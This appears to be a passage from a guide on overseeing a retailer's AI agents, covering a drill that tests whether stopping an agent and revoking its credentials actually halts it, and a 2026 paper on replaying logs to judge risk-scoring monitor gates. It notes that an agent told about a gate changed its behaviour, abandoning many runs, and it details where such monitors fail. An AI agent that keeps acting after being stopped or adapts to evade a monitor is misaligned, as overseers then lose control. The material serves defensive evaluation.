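A revocation drill measures how long an agent can keep acting after someone tries to stop it. It has to cover both stopping the agent's work and withdrawing its credentials, since one doesn't guarantee the other. The retailer could run it as follows:

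1. Start a long task for an invented shopper, with a refund request already waiting at the billing agent.
2. Stop the support agent and withdraw its credentials, noting the time.
3. Keep sending harmless requests with the tokens that the server issued earlier.
4. Record when each system first rejects them, and whether the billing agent still pays the waiting refund.

The drill would reveal a cached permission that still works after it has been withdrawn. If the database still accepts requests after an hour, the retailer knows that its "stop" button takes at least an hour to work there. OpenAI recommends practising for a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data before giving an agent broad autonomy. It also advises companies to decide in advance who responds and what must happen before the agent can resume work.

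Many companies would respond slowly. In the survey that SecureWorld reports, 32% could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 55% would need hours and manual steps. Another 8% would find it only in a scheduled review, and 4% only after it had done measurable damage. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day takes about 1,700 in four hours. Few of those would normally be harmful, but many might be after a successful attack.

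Automatic blocking would be faster, but only 11% of organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey blocked out-of-scope actions automatically. Another 38% required a person's approval and 24% a log entry.

### Replaying recorded runs before a change

After a failed test, the retailer will probably want to change something, such as how readily its monitor blocks an action. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company can use its existing logs to estimate the risk of such a change before making it. The paper's main example is a monitor that scores the risk of each tool call and a gate that acts on the score. When a score is too high, a stopping gate ends the run, while a retry gate refuses the action but lets the agent try something else.

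The October 2026 method has five steps:

1. **Declare the change.** The company specifies the new rule, what counts as harm, how it values a stopped run, and the result that would justify approval.
2. **Replay each run.** Software applies the old and new rules to the recorded inputs, without carrying anything out, until the rules first disagree.
3. **Read what the log settles.** If the rules never disagree, the recorded outcome stands. If the new rule would have stopped the run, the company keeps the harm up to that point and adds its declared value for the stop.
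4. **Resolve the other runs.** After a refusal, the agent would have done something that the log doesn't contain. The company restores a saved copy of the environment and reruns the agent from there, uses similar recorded cases, or calculates the best and worst outcomes.
5. **Decide.** The company compares the bounds with the limits it set in step 1, or works out what evidence is missing.

For a retry gate, the calculation is

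**q = q₀ + m × p**

Here q is the share of runs that would end in harm under the new rule, q₀ is the share already known from the log to end that way, m is the share still unresolved, and p is the share of unresolved runs that would end in harm. Without reruns, p could be anything from 0 to 1, so we know from the log only that q is between q₀ and q₀ + m.

Zhao and colleagues tested two retry gates on a log of 7,200 runs by an agent that executes commands in an isolated environment. They counted an action as harmful if it broke a rule of that environment. They would approve a gate only if the upper 95% bound on harm was at most 25% and the lower 95% bound on task success was at least 37%.

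| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the gate would refuse an action | 14% | 41% |
| Harm rate according to the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Estimate after rerunning the unresolved part | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate when the gate actually ran | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision | Reject | Approve |

The log alone was not enough to make either decision, but the targeted reruns led to the same decisions as live tests of the gates. For gate 1, 10.1% of runs were unresolved, and the reruns imply that about 35% of those would end in harm. A company that treated every refusal as the end of the run would have estimated a harm rate of 24.4% and might have approved the gate.

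With the log already available, the reruns needed about half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach both decisions reliably. The researchers calculated the size of that live test afterwards, so the saving is less certain than the match in decisions. The reruns slightly underestimated live harm in all four retry-gate comparisons.

The experiments also show that a log needs to record when harm happened during a run. Suppose a recorded run has four actions with risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, and the new gate stops anything above 0.94. The gate would end the run at the third action, preventing harm at the fourth but not at the second. A log that records only that the run was harmful can't distinguish these cases. In one test of a stopping gate, the guaranteed upper limit on the harm rate was 6.4% when the log included the timing of harm and 15.9% when it didn't.

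The method assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent doesn't react to the new rule in advance. The edited description of the retailer's lookup tool would break the first assumption, possibly without the retailer knowing. The second failed when the researchers told the agent about the gate, and it abandoned 181 of 400 runs, more than the old logs predicted.

A model upgrade makes the old log far less useful. In one test, a new model reproduced none of 99 recorded runs, so replay gave no conclusive results. The retailer would have needed new runs from the start to assess its March upgrade.

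The result of a rerun also depends on the workspace it starts from. In another experiment, one agent did part of a task and a second agent continued in the same workspace. The harm rate was 11.5% in this live relay and about 12% when the second agent was tested from a saved copy of the first agent's workspace, but 17.8% when it was tested in a clean workspace, which overstated how dangerous it was.

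All of these results come from agents built on one family of fairly small open-weight models, in a command-line environment and a simulated airline booking service, both of which are easy to save and restore. The retailer can save and restore its own database, but it can't do the same for a shopper's inbox or the delivery company's system. For actions that depend on those, it would have to accept wide bounds or run a cautious live trial.

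Replay also creates a privacy problem. To rerun the support agent from the middle of a complaint, the retailer would have to keep the shopper's email, the order record and everything else in the agent's context at that point. OpenAI advises companies to minimise and protect such content, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that logs and saved states can hold user data. If the retailer then uses another agent to investigate incidents, the log becomes another source of private data that an agent can leak.

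The retailer can reduce the conflict by deciding in advance what it will use the log to test. To test a stricter stopping gate, it could keep the outcome and the risk score, cost and any harm at each step, and delete the text of the emails. To test a retry gate, it would also need the saved states, which it could build from its invented shoppers.
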